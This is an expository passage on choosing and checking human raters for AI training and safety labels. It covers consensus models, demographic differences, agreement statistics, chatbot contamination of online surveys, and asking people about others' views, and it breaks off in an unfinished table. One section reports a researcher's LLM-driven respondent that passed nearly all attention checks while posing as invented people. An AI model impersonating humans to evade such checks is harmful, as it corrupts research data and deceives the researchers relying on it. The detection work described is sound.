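A population can also have several answer keys, as when image labellers from different regions use different names for the same object. The consensus method can then badly misjudge people in the smaller group. Suppose two groups give the same answers to half of a set of true-or-false questions and opposite answers to the other half. A woman from the smaller group who knows all of her own group's answers will match an expert from the larger group on 50% of the questions, as often as someone tossing a coin would. If she is the only member of her group in the sample, the method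 estimates her competence as zero and gives her vote no weight.

With enough people from both groups, the matches would show two large factors, and the researcher would know that something was wrong. Newer versions of the method can then estimate a separate key for each group. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) describes one such version for subjects such as technology acceptance and leadership, where groups may hold incompatible beliefs, each true by the standard of the group that holds it. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) extends a model of this kind to study opinions about AI.

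None of these methods can detect a group that is missing from the sample. If all the raters come from the larger group, they will pass the single-factor test, so the researcher needs another reason to believe that the rest of the town shares their answer key.

Those grounds can come from knowing how people live. Handwerker and Wozniak (1997), in *Sampling strategies for the collection of cultural data*, argue that differences in cultural data should reflect differences in life experience that affect how people make sense of their lives. If so, a nonrandom sample is good enough when it includes people with each kind of experience relevant to the question. Boster found that women knew more about manioc than men, and that women from the same family or neighbourhood gave more similar answers than unrelated women. In a study in Mexico that Romney and colleagues cite, older women and healers agreed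 more about diseases than younger women and non-healers did. Someone who studied only healers might have overestimated how much the rest of the community agreed.

For the remark about school, the relevant experience is probably leaving school early. To find out whether a town considers the remark rude, a researcher could recruit ten early leavers and ten graduates in whatever way is convenient and compare their answers. If the two groups agree, their proportions in the sample hardly matter. The method can fail if the researcher overlooks another experience that affects people's answers.

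### Where a shared environment ends

Psychologists have often assumed that their subjects' surroundings don't matter much, and have mostly written about "people" in general even when their samples were narrow. *The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) cites an analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 96% of subjects came from Western industrialised countries with 12% of the world's population. In the top social psychology journal, 67% of the American samples were entirely undergraduates on psychology courses.

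Henrich and colleagues reviewed subjects that researchers had treated as universal, leaving out values and personality, which everyone expects to vary. They found substantial differences even in visual perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A team in the 1960s tested people in a range of societies, most of them small-scale, and found that the strength of the illusion varied. Even on a factual question about which line was longer, people's answers depended partly on where they had grown up.

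The review compares industrialised with small-scale societies, Western with non-Western industrialised societies, Americans with other Westerners, and American students or graduates with other Americans. Only the last comparison matters for a study whose target population is American adults, but nearly all of them matter for a study that uses American students to represent everyone who uses a chatbot.

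Henrich and colleagues consider it reasonable to generalise from a narrow sample if there is good evidence that populations vary little on the subject, or if the sample is near the middle of the human range. Western samples were frequently at the extremes of the data, so they often don't meet the second condition. Henrich and colleagues still expect people everywhere to have a great deal in common, but they argue that nobody can find out what it is by studying Western students alone.

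### Four tasks with American raters

Even within one country, some groups may do better or worse on factual tasks. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) tested this with 1,484 Americans from Prolific, in samples matched to the population on sex, age and race. Separate groups answered reading-comprehension questions, rated how offensive Reddit comments were, rewrote work emails to make them more polite, and rated the politeness of the original and rewritten emails. The dataset is called POPQUORN.

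The table lists the statistically significant differences between demographic groups in the three tasks for which Pei and Jurgens compared them. Each figure is relative to a baseline group (Asian raters, 18-to-25-year-olds, men or people with a high school education), with the other characteristics held constant.

| Task and scale | Race | Age | Gender | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (0 to 1) | White −0.06, Black −0.09, Hispanic −0.15 | 40 to 59: 0.07 to 0.12 higher | Women −0.03 | Graduate degree +0.06 |
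| Offensiveness (1 to 5) | White −0.10, Black +0.18, Hispanic −0.41 | Most groups from 25 to 54: 0.09 to 0.19 lower; 60 to 64: 0.31 higher; over 65: 0.12 higher | Non-binary −0.24 | None |
| Politeness (1 to 5) | White +0.06, Black +0.19 | All older groups: 0.08 to 0.31 higher | Women −0.04 | College or graduate degree about −0.14 |

The factual task, reading comprehension, also had demographic differences, and they were the largest relative to the length of the scale. The biggest gap was 15% of the scale, compared with 10% for offensiveness and 8% for politeness. This seems to contradict the hypothesis that a narrow sample can answer factual questions.

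But groups can differ in accuracy and still share an answer key. In the reading task, people read a passage and highlighted the words that answered a question, or indicated that the passage contained no answer. They were scored on how closely their highlighting overlapped with the official answer. Under the consensus model, lower scores mean lower competence, which a researcher can make up for by asking more people. Combining the four or five answers to each question gave a score of 0.75, while individuals in the reference group (young Asian men with a high school education) averaged 0.58. So the combined answer may not depend on who takes the test, even though the average score does. Pei and Jurgens didn't test this directly, because they compared the groups only on individual scores and didn't combine each group's answers separately.

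The scores also depend on things other than understanding. Pei and Jurgens found that people often located the right answer but highlighted too many words, which lowered their score. They also checked 50 imperfect answers by hand and found eight where the workers were right and the official answer was wrong.

The offensiveness and politeness questions asked what the rater personally thought, so the answers combine knowledge of a norm with an attitude. Black raters scored the same comments about 0.29 points more offensive than White raters did. A developer who hired only White raters would therefore underestimate Black readers' offensiveness scores by about 0.29 points on average. For a population one-eighth Black and otherwise White, the overall average would be only about 0.04 points too low. These are averages over 1,500 comments, and the gap could be much wider for some comments.

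Pei and Jurgens also compared their raters' scores with the comments' original scores, which came from an earlier project. White raters' average scores correlated at 0.66 with the original ones, and Black and Asian raters' averages at about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens suggest that the original raters were probably White, but the difference is weak evidence about who they were. Each comment had about nine ratings, so a typical comment would have had perhaps six White raters and one Black rater. Given how much individuals disagreed, averaging one rating instead of six would by itself reduce a correlation of 0.66 to roughly 0.4.

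The researchers used a tool much like the consensus method to decide which participants to trust. Before the main offensiveness study, they ran a pilot with eight people, calculated a competence score for each, and removed one person who scored below 0.1. That person may have been careless or may have had an unusual sense of what is offensive.

Pei and Jurgens state that people's backgrounds mattered in the rewriting task, but they don't compare the emails that different groups wrote. The results suggest that the writers and raters shared a norm of politeness. The 257 writers added thanks, positive words and "please", and 506 other people gave the rewritten emails an average politeness score of 3.6, compared with 2.8 for the originals. No demographic difference in the politeness ratings was much above 0.3, so the rewritten emails would probably still have scored higher even if young adults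 had rated all of them and people in their early fifties had rated all the originals.

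## Agreement between raters

Agreement between raters depends on who the raters are as well as on the items they label, so a narrow pool can distort it just as it can distort an average. This matters because researchers who collect labels usually report agreement and treat a high figure as a sign that the labels are sound.

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, how often two raters give an item the same label. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) lists figures from earlier work on human preferences: 73% to 77% for summaries, 63% for helpful and harmless chatbot replies, and 60% for music. These figures are less impressive than they look, because two people choosing between two options by coin toss would agree 50% of the time. Chance agreement is even higher when one label is rare. If two raters each call a random 5% of replies harmful, they will agree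 on 90.5% of the replies.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is how often two labels for the same item differ. Expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset, regardless of item, would differ. Alpha is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict. When two options are equally popular, expected disagreement is 50%, so 63% agreement gives an alpha of 1 − 0.37/0.5, or 0.26.

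Researchers use percentage agreement to show that a second rater would probably have chosen the same label. They use Krippendorff's alpha to show that the raters were responding to the items and not just favouring a frequent label. By a common rule of thumb, labels are reliable if alpha is at least 0.8, and good enough for tentative conclusions if it is above 0.67.

Alpha also depends on how researchers record the answers. When Broukhim and colleagues asked people to compare two written replies, alpha was 0.23 for their scores but 0.03 for their choices of "A", "B" or "tie". "A" meant whichever reply came first, and the order varied, so two people who preferred the same reply often recorded opposite letters.

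Neither measure compares the labels with anything outside the pool. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), two researchers judged whether survey answers came from a chatbot. Their alpha was 0.72, but one in five of the participants they suspected had neither admitted using AI nor copied and pasted suspiciously.

### Perfect agreement in half a population

Suppose a population has two groups of equal size. People in the same group always agree, but the groups give opposite answers on 20% of items. If all the raters come from one group, agreement is 100% and alpha is 1.

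If raters within each group always agree but the two groups disagree on 20% of items, an even mix has 10% disagreement overall, because two randomly chosen raters come from different groups half the time. Agreement is therefore 90%, and if "yes" and "no" are equally common, alpha is 1 − 0.1/0.5, or 0.8. A pool drawn from only one group would have an alpha of 1, so a developer comparing the two pools would probably prefer it, even though it leaves out half the population.

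Even the mixed pool's 90% agreement is little indication that a fifth of the items are contested. Alpha can be more informative. Suppose one group calls the contested items harmful, and nobody calls anything else harmful. Then "harmful" makes up 10% of all labels, so expected disagreement is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, and alpha falls to 0.44 even though percentage agreement is still 90%.

If the missing group made up 70% of the population, the one-group pool would produce the wrong majority label for 20% of items, even though its raters agreed perfectly. High agreement in a narrow pool therefore can't show that the population shares a judgement.

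Low agreement is more informative than high agreement. If graduates on Prolific disagree about whether a reply is rude, then the population that includes them isn't unanimous either, unless the graduates were careless or had no real opinion.

### Why raters agree

Raters could reach an alpha of 0.9 for any of three reasons. Everyone in the target population may share the relevant facts or norms, as the Guatemalan informants' town did about which diseases were contagious. The raters may resemble one another, like graduates who all find the remark about paying attention at school funny. Or they may have taken their answers from the same outside source.

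Comparing graduates with early leavers can separate a shared norm from mere similarity, but not if both groups ask ChatGPT.

### Answers from chatbots

People who use chatbots to answer surveys give similar answers. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy, and also asked whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 participants suspected of using a chatbot, 16 chose a scientist, often Alan Turing, compared with only one of the other participants in the main analysis. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports a survey of researchers who collect data from crowdworkers. Of the 44 who had seen chatbot use, 32% had noticed very similar answers from different workers.

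Estimates of how common AI use is in online surveys depend on the platform and on what researchers count. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* compared the keystrokes of 928 people with the answers they submitted. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) used five tests, including checks of typing patterns and instructions in transparent text that only software would notice. Of 211 people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed at least one test. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* looked for fully automated agents among 5,200 respondents.

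| Source | What it counted | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | People who pasted suspiciously or admitted using AI | 8% | 84% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | People who submitted text they had not typed | About 9% | Not studied |
| Zhang and colleagues | People who failed at least one of five tests | 6% | 41% |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Automated agents | 1% or less | 11–16% |

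Labels that Mechanical Turk's workers produced after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 therefore deserve suspicion.

The figures for Prolific vary more than the table suggests. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, cites a 2024 sample in which 34% said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. Sehgal and colleagues found ChatGPT use in only 1% of submissions. Both figures could be right, because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of submissions, so someone who used a chatbot once affects the first much more. The 1% may also be low because many submissions probably required no writing, and because people who donate their chat histories to researchers may be unusually honest.

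Researchers have traditionally caught careless participants with attention checks, such as an instruction to choose "disagree" for a particular question. Westwood built an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of such checks. It used OpenAI's o4-mini, a model far behind today's best. For each run, the program was given an invented person's age, education, income and other details. It kept its earlier answers in memory and made plausible typing mistakes.

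Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing one survey is much easier than maintaining a believable account on a platform that tracks its members' devices and histories. One of them, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific and led the study of 5,200 respondents, which Prolific funded. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood objects to that study because outsiders can't test Prolific's detector. But Zhang and colleagues' results are also reassuring about Prolific, since its 6% failure rate did not differ significantly from the rate among people who took the survey in person.

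### Why copied answers mislead a consensus method

Copied answers violate the consensus method's assumption that people answer independently. Three raters who paste in the same chatbot's answers will match on every question. The method will estimate each one's competence as 1, even if the chatbot is often wrong, and their votes will outweigh everyone else's. Removing raters who disagree with the rest won't help, because the copied answers agree with one another.

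Majority voting has a similar problem. Suppose five people label each reply, and two of them use the same chatbot to choose their labels. The developer then has four sources rather than five, and the chatbot gets two votes. Whenever the other three people are split, the chatbot's side wins.

Copying also inflates percentage agreement, though usually not by much. Suppose raters who work alone agree with one another, and with the chatbot, on 70% of items. If a share s of the raters use the chatbot, both members of a pair use it with probability s², so agreement rises to 70 + 30s² percent. Agreement would be 70.2% at the 8% chatbot use that Xu and Malkin found on Prolific, and 91% at the 84% they found on Mechanical Turk.

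These calculations assume that people who copy their written answers also copy their labels, which may not be true. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67% of suspected chatbot users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the other participants. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all got it right, so the suspected users probably clicked an answer themselves without much thought. Careless clicking reduces agreement, so chatbot use could make the same study's written explanations look too similar and its ratings look too inconsistent.

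A representative sample wouldn't solve the problem. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that chatbot-written answers vary less than people's and tend to follow the dominant patterns in the training data, so they can hide real differences even within a diverse sample. If early leavers and graduates both paste in a chatbot's answer about the school remark, the researcher will wrongly conclude that education makes no difference.

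### Agreement with oneself

Raters who change their minds from one day to the next will also disagree with one another. Ghafouri and colleagues, who argue that raters often make up opinions on the spot, looked for such changes in two datasets. In PRISM, 1,500 people scored chatbot replies from 1 to 100, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

Some PRISM participants scored exactly the same reply more than once, and in 44 cases their scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave a chatbot's routine answer to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. These cases show that a person's ratings of the same reply can vary widely, but not how often they do, because the search for repeated ratings kept only those that differed.

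PluriHarms contained a few pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 17% of these comparisons, a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One pair asked how to find weaknesses in an app, and 22% of raters had a gap that large. Their changes went in both directions, so the prompts' average scores were almost identical, at 48 and 49. But for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the averages were 80 and 65. A larger sample would cancel out the random changes but not an effect of wording that pushes most people the same way. (The reactor prompts may not have been quite equivalent, since only one of them mentioned ignoring alarms.)

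Ghafouri and colleagues also wanted to measure inconsistency across all the prompts, most of which had no close match. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme. For comparison, they repeatedly drew the same number of prompts at random from everything that person had rated:

inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme / average variance of the random sets

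A ratio well below 1 means the person scored prompts on the same theme more alike than random prompts, and a ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference. Each person has their own baseline, so someone who uses the whole scale doesn't automatically look inconsistent.

Most people's average ratio was below 1, so their answers were more structured than random answers. The ratios varied smoothly from person to person, with no separate cluster of bad raters. Age, education, politics and psychological measures hardly predicted a person's ratio, which suggests that a more representative sample would contain about as much inconsistency.

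The less consistent half of the raters were also more lenient, giving harm scores 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. In simulations with five raters per prompt, using only the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that ordinary averages give too much weight to unstable, permissive judgements. But a high ratio can also come from careful judgement. Someone who scores a question about privacy law at 5 and a plan to stalk a neighbour at 95 has good reason for the high variance within the privacy theme. Lenient people who save high scores for the worst prompts may look inconsistent in the same way. A developer who removed these raters would improve agreement by discarding an attitude that part of the population holds.

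Repeating items is a more direct test. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of them would add $250 to a $5,000 project. However, repeats can't show that people understand a question differently. If one rater thinks "helpful" means informative and another thinks it means comforting, they can disagree even though each is consistent.

### How many raters a reliable average needs

If individual ratings are noisy, researchers can average several. Broukhim and colleagues measured how many ratings this takes by asking 94 Americans from Prolific to score pairs of chatbot replies to 100 prompts. About half the participants read the replies, and the others heard a synthetic voice speak them.

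Their main measure was the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies and not from raters or chance. For a single rater it was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio. If r is the figure for one rater, the reliability of an average of k raters is:

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With about nine raters per reply, reliability was 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio. By the usual standards, 0.5 is moderate and 0.75 is good. For text, reliability is 0.49 with three raters and 0.56 with four, and reaching 0.9 would take 29.

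The formula includes only the number of raters, k, and how well they agree, r. As k grows, reliability approaches 1 for any pool in which r is above zero, including one that leaves out most of the population. Reliability measures how closely a panel's average would match that of another panel recruited in the same way. The developer whose raters were 90% under 45 could hire enough of them to get 32% every time, but the true figure would still be 40%.

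Broukhim and colleagues' results show that a reliable average from one situation may be a poor guide to preferences in another. The readers and the listeners came from the same pool, and each panel's averages were fairly reliable, but the two panels preferred the same reply for only 53 of the 100 prompts. Some of the mismatches were close enough to be due to chance, and the panels agreed more often when preferences were strong. Still, a developer could not safely have used the readers' choices to design a voice assistant, even one meant only for Americans on Prolific.

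A narrow pool of raters can make reliability look better. When groups disagree about which replies are good, the disagreement counts as noise, so a mixed panel needs more raters than a uniform one to reach the same reliability. A developer who tries to reach a given reliability at the lowest cost will therefore tend to recruit similar raters.

Broukhim and colleagues suggest having an AI model score the replies first, to save about a third of the cost on some prompts. Prompts where the model's scores are far apart would get two human raters and the rest would get three, because people tended to agree more when the gap was large. But those people were all Americans recruited through Prolific. In the example of the two opposed groups, raters drawn from only one group agree perfectly on the contested items, so their agreement would be a poor guide to where extra raters are needed.

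Nine raters from one pool give a good estimate of what that pool thinks of a reply. A developer could instead recruit three raters from each of three groups. Each group's average rating of a single reply would be noisy, with a reliability of about 0.5 for text. But over hundreds of replies most of the noise would cancel out, and the developer could see whether the groups consistently differed.

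## Questions about what other people think

A developer whose raters are mostly graduates can recruit early school leavers, or it can ask the graduates what early school leavers would think. Election polling offers good evidence that something like the second option can work. People know a fair amount about the politics of their relatives, neighbours and colleagues, so asking them about other people gives information about the views of many who never joined the survey.

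### "Who will you vote for?" and "Who will win?"

*Forecasting Elections* (Rothschild and Wolfers, 2012) compares how accurately two questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, predict elections. About a month before a presidential election, interviewers usually ask people whom they will vote for and, in many years, which candidate they think will carry their state. The same people answer both questions in the same interview, so a difference in accuracy can't come from a difference in the sample.

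The data covered 13,208 people and 345 state races in ten elections from 1952 to 2008. The samples were small, with 38 people per race on average. The candidate most respondents expected to win did win in 80.9% of the races, while the candidate most respondents intended to vote for won in 69.3%. These were different candidates in 76 races, and the expected winner won about three-quarters of those.

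Voters who changed their minds at the last minute can't explain much of the difference. Interviewers asked people after each election how they had voted, and even then the majority in the sample matched the state's winner in only 70.4% of races. In a sample of a few dozen people, the majority will often support the losing side, but many of those supporters know that their side is losing.

To turn expectations into a forecast of the vote, Rothschild and Wolfers assume that each person has a rough impression of the Democrat's coming vote share. The impressions are right on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and a person names the Democrat if their impression is above 50%. Then:

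share expecting the Democrat to win = Φ((Democrat's vote share − 0.5) / 0.15)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance from the average into a probability. If 75% of people expect the Democrat to win, working backwards gives a forecast of 60% of the vote for the Democrat.

An impression with an error of 15 points is about as accurate as a poll of 11 random voters, because the result from m random voters in a close race has a standard deviation of 0.5/√m, which is 0.15 when m is 11. Friends tend to vote alike, so they provide less information than random voters. In a survey from 2000 that asked people how the members of their circle had voted, just under half of the variation in votes was common to the circle. Allowing for this, about 20 friends are as informative as 11 random voters, so Rothschild and Wolfers write that people answer as if they had polled twenty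 friends. The number describes how accurate the impressions were, and nobody observed respondents polling their friends.

### A sample with only one party's voters

Rothschild and Wolfers then skewed the sample on purpose by dropping everyone who intended to vote Republican. They forecast each race from the expectations of the remaining Democrats, about 19 people per race. They also made forecasts using only Republicans. Asking either group how they would vote would have been useless, since everyone in it would choose the same party.

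The forecasts needed a correction, which works in three steps:

1. Remove the group's usual optimism. Over all the races, the share of Democrats who expected a Democratic win was 20.3 points higher than the formula implies for the whole population. Among Republicans it was 11.2 points lower.
2. Move the result towards the average race, because a sample of 19 often gives an extreme figure by chance. For the Democrats, this step reduced a typical race's distance from the average by about 40%, and by more when the sample was very small.
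3. Convert the result into a vote share with the formula.

The table compares these forecasts with forecasts based on the full sample's voting intentions. The full sample included both parties and was twice as large, and its voting intentions were also corrected for bias and small samples.

| People asked who would win | Average error of their expectations | Average error of the full sample's intentions | Races in which the expectations were closer |
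|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats only | 5.0 points | 5.6 points | 53% |
| Republicans only | 4.8 points | 5.4 points | 56% |

The differences are small, and the evidence of any advantage is weak for the Democrats. But half a sample, all from one party, did at least as well with the question about other people as the whole sample did with the usual question.

Most of the improvement comes from asking people who they expect to win instead of how they intend to vote. In a tied race, if Democrats were as optimistic as usual, about 70% of them would expect their candidate to win. Without any correction, the formula would turn this into a forecast of 58% of the vote, which is 8 points too high. A forecast based on the same people's voting intentions would be 50 points too high.

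Removing the last 8 points requires past results. Rothschild and Wolfers calculated the correction from the same races they were forecasting, so a pollster using it on a new election should expect to do somewhat worse. An AI developer would have more trouble, because there are no election results to show how many people find a chatbot's reply rude. The Democrats in this test also came from a survey that selects people at random, so they were probably typical Democrats with typical friends. People paid to rate chatbot replies may know a narrower range of people.

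### Friends, payments and surprising answers

Pollsters can also ask people how their social contacts will vote. *Asking about social circles improves election predictions* (Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) reports that the answers predicted the 2016 US and 2017 French presidential elections better than people's own intentions did. *Asking about Social Circles Improves Election Predictions Even with Many Political Parties* (Bruine de Bruin, Galesic and colleagues, 2022) reports the same for two multiparty elections. In 2020, according to Galesic and Bruine de Bruin, questions about social circles and expected state winners wrongly pointed to a narrow Electoral College victory for Donald Trump, although their average error across states seemed to be lower than that of the traditional questions.

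Asking people what their friends think may help because they answer more honestly. Galesic told the Santa Fe Institute that people who are embarrassed to admit supporting an unpopular candidate are less embarrassed to say that their friends do. It may also help because the friends are a broader sample. The developer whose raters were 90% under 45 estimated that 32% of users would call a reply unsafe, when 40% would. If the developer asked about the raters' friends instead, and 80% of each rater's friends were in the rater's own age group, 74% of the friends would be under 45. An accurate report of their views would give an estimate of 35%, reducing the error from 8 points to 5. The error would disappear only if the raters chose their friends without regard to age.

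In a method that the economists Krupka and Weber published in 2013, participants rate how socially appropriate an action is and earn money if their rating matches the most common one among the other participants. This gives them a reason to report the norm rather than their own opinion, but only the norm among people in the study. Graduates on Prolific would earn most by predicting how other graduates on Prolific will rate the school remark. Their ratings would reflect the town's norm only if the rest of the town shares that view.

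The "surprisingly popular" rule, which Prelec, Seung and McCoy published in 2017, is for questions on which the majority may be wrong. Each person answers and predicts how many others will give each answer. The rule picks the answer that is more common than people predicted. In McCoy and Prelec's example of the misleading clue, the statement is false but 70% of people vote "true". They don't know whether the clue reached 80% of people or 70%, so if they reason correctly they predict, on average, that about 75% will vote "true". "False" gets 30% of the votes when people expected 25%, so the rule correctly picks it. The rule works only if the people with better information are in the sample. The question must also have a correct answer, so the rule can't settle whether a remark is offensive to someone.

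### Raters who predict another group's reactions

In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) asked Mechanical Turk raters whether YouTube comments on American cable news videos offended them. They also asked whether each comment would offend people of other political affiliations, which they call vicarious offence. Each comment had about 20 raters, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six independents.

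The table uses Cohen's kappa to show how closely the majority views matched on 1,110 general political comments. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and is interpreted like Krippendorff's alpha.

| Group making the prediction | Group whose offence they predicted | Prediction against that group's real answers | Predictors' own offence against that group's real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.38 | 0.34 |
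| Independents | Democrats | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Democrats | Independents | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The predictions were hardly more informative than the predictors' own reactions. A developer with no Republican raters would have learned about as much by asking Democrats what offended them as by asking what they thought would offend Republicans.

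Weerasooriya and colleagues conclude that Republicans were the least understood group and also the worst at understanding others. The second claim is shaky, because Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, reanalysed the data with comments about abortion and guns included and found that Republicans predicted independents' reactions better than Democrats did (0.32 against 0.27). Independents were also better than Democrats at predicting Republicans' reactions (0.35 against 0.25), whereas the table shows Democrats slightly ahead.

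All of these scores are low partly because the groups' real answers were noisy. Pandita and colleagues report an alpha of only 0.14 among Republicans. By the formula for averaging several raters, a panel of six would have a reliability of about 0.5, so even a second panel of Republicans would have predicted the first panel's answers only moderately well.

Predictors could agree with each other and still be wrong. Democrats and independents agreed with each other about what would offend Republicans (0.49) more than either group agreed with the Republicans themselves. On 600 comments that mentioned abortion, Republicans and independents agreed fairly well about what would offend Democrats (0.57), but their predictions were unrelated to the Democrats' answers (−0.05 and 0.00). A moderation team without Democrats would have seemed consistent while misjudging what offended them. But the Democrats'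 answers to these comments didn't match anyone else's either, so they may have been too noisy for anyone to predict.

A yes-or-no prediction also treats a group as if its members all agreed. *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked for percentages instead. First, 546 men and women on Prolific judged whether online comments were toxic, with at least 50 of each sex judging each of the 120 comments. Another 258 people then estimated what percentage of women, or of men, would call each comment toxic.

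The estimates varied less from person to person than direct ratings did, because a single estimate can express a split within the group and a single rating can't. But they were biased, too low for comments that most of the group found toxic and too high for the rest. So when everyone charged the same, asking the group directly was better at every budget Duan and colleagues tried. Estimates from outsiders were better only when members of the group were much more expensive to recruit and the budget was small. Asking outsiders to estimate both sexes' views at once reduced the bias.

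Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, added non-binary participants and found that people underestimated, on average, how many members of a group would call a comment toxic. Averaging more people's estimates soon stopped helping because people made the same errors. Amin and colleagues also asked language models for estimates, and a single model's estimate of women's views was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. However, on a set of chatbot safety ratings, an open-weight model's error grew as the group became more narrowly defined, and it was generally larger for less common racial groups. These groups are the most likely to be missing from a pool of raters.

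### When people misjudge others

Questions about other people can correct for a skewed sample only if respondents have noticed what others think. Respondents often have by the end of an election campaign, but not many months earlier. Rothschild and Wolfers collected other polls from several countries that had asked people both whom they intended to vote for and whom they expected to win. In the last 90 days before an election, expectations correctly predicted the winner in 83% of polls and intentions in 76%. More than 180 days before, expectations were right in only 48% and intentions in 63%.

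Respondents can also share the same wrong expectation for years. In *Vote Expectations Versus Vote Intentions*, Murr, Stegmaier and Lewis-Beck tested forecasts of British elections from 1987 to 2017. A model based on who people expected to win named the right party in 80% of months, compared with 73% for the same model based on how people intended to vote. But before the 1997 election, which Labour won by a landslide, the expectations model was right in 15% of months and the intentions model in 62%. Labour had lost the previous four elections, so perhaps people found it hard to believe it would win.

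People talk about elections much more than about whether a chatbot has insulted them, so raters probably know less about how their neighbours feel about chatbot insults. They do at least distinguish other people's reactions from their own. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) found large differences between raters' answers about harm to themselves and harm to others.

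The argument also requires people to have varied contacts, or to know how unusual their contacts are. Voters who realise that their friends lean left can allow for it, but they may not know how far their circle is from the average. This matters because just under half of the variation in votes was shared within social circles. Similarly, graduates on Prolific may have few friends who left school at fifteen. Even regular contact doesn't guarantee accuracy. Most women know plenty of men, but Amin and colleagues found that women were markedly worse than men at estimating how many men would find a comment toxic.

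Finally, people may forecast what they hope for. In Rothschild and Wolfers's data, 71% of respondents expected their own candidate to carry the state. Some of this optimism is reasonable, because people who base a forecast on themselves and ten friends have at least one vote for their own side. In a close race, that vote alone would lead 63% of people to expect their candidate to win. Rothschild and Wolfers estimate that their full model explains about half of the 40-point gap between the two parties' expectations. Wishful thinking could account for the rest. A researcher can subtract this bias if it stays the same from one question to the next, as the correction for the one-party samples assumes. But it may vary, because a rater who enjoys a joke may be more reluctant to believe that it hurts people than a voter is to believe an unfavorable poll.

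An accurate report of what most people think can still miss a minority's view. Suppose a fifth of a town left school early, and the remark about paying attention at school offends 60% of them but only 10% of everyone else, which is 20% of the town overall. Graduates could correctly report that most people wouldn't mind, and could even get the 20% right, but the developer still wouldn't learn that the remark offends most early leavers. The developer could ask the graduates to predict early leavers' reactions, but raters made that kind of prediction poorly. Recruiting a few early leavers as well would work better. When Duan and colleagues combined outsiders' estimates with one to three ratings per comment from the group itself, the results almost always improved.

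## Individual attitudes about harm, safety and policy

To find out whether the school remark offends early leavers, a developer has to ask some of them. But many other groups might also feel differently from the usual raters, and the developer can't recruit them all. "Does this offend you?" has no shared answer that a few graduates could give for everyone, so if the hypothesis is right, narrow samples should do worse on questions like this than on any others, and mostly they do. Yet the characteristics researchers usually record, such as age, gender and ethnicity, don't predict well how any one person will answer.

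### Eight datasets that describe their raters

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) measured how much raters' countries and demographics affect their judgements of safety. They followed the citations of well-known safety datasets, searched major AI conference papers for the words "culture", "dataset" and "safety", and found 1,062 candidates. Only eight datasets recorded both the raters' demographics and where they came from.

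In four of the eight datasets, people judged the output of AI systems: chatbot conversations in DICES-990 and PRISM, and generated images in DIVE and CulturalFrames. In D3CODE, CREHate and NLPositionality they judged written comments, and in Severity they rated how serious various harmful topics were. Saakyan and colleagues assigned each rater to a cultural zone, such as Latin America or Orthodox Europe, from a map that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel based on the World Values Survey. The zones reflect values and history more than geography, so the Philippines is in the Latin America zone.

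They then fitted a multilevel model, which splits each rating into parts:

rating = baseline + group terms + rater effect + item effect + residual

The baseline is the average rating. The group terms add or subtract a fixed amount for each group the rater belongs to. The rater effect is how much stricter that person is than other people in the same groups, and the item effect is how much worse the item is than a typical one. The residual is what remains, such as one person's dislike of one joke.

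Saakyan and colleagues first fitted the model without group terms and measured the variance of the rater effects, then added the group terms to see how much that variance fell. It would fall by 100% if strictness depended entirely on group membership, and hardly at all if membership were irrelevant.

| Dataset | Fall after adding demographics | Fall after adding cultural zone | Items that only one quadrant would call unsafe |
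|---|---|---|---|
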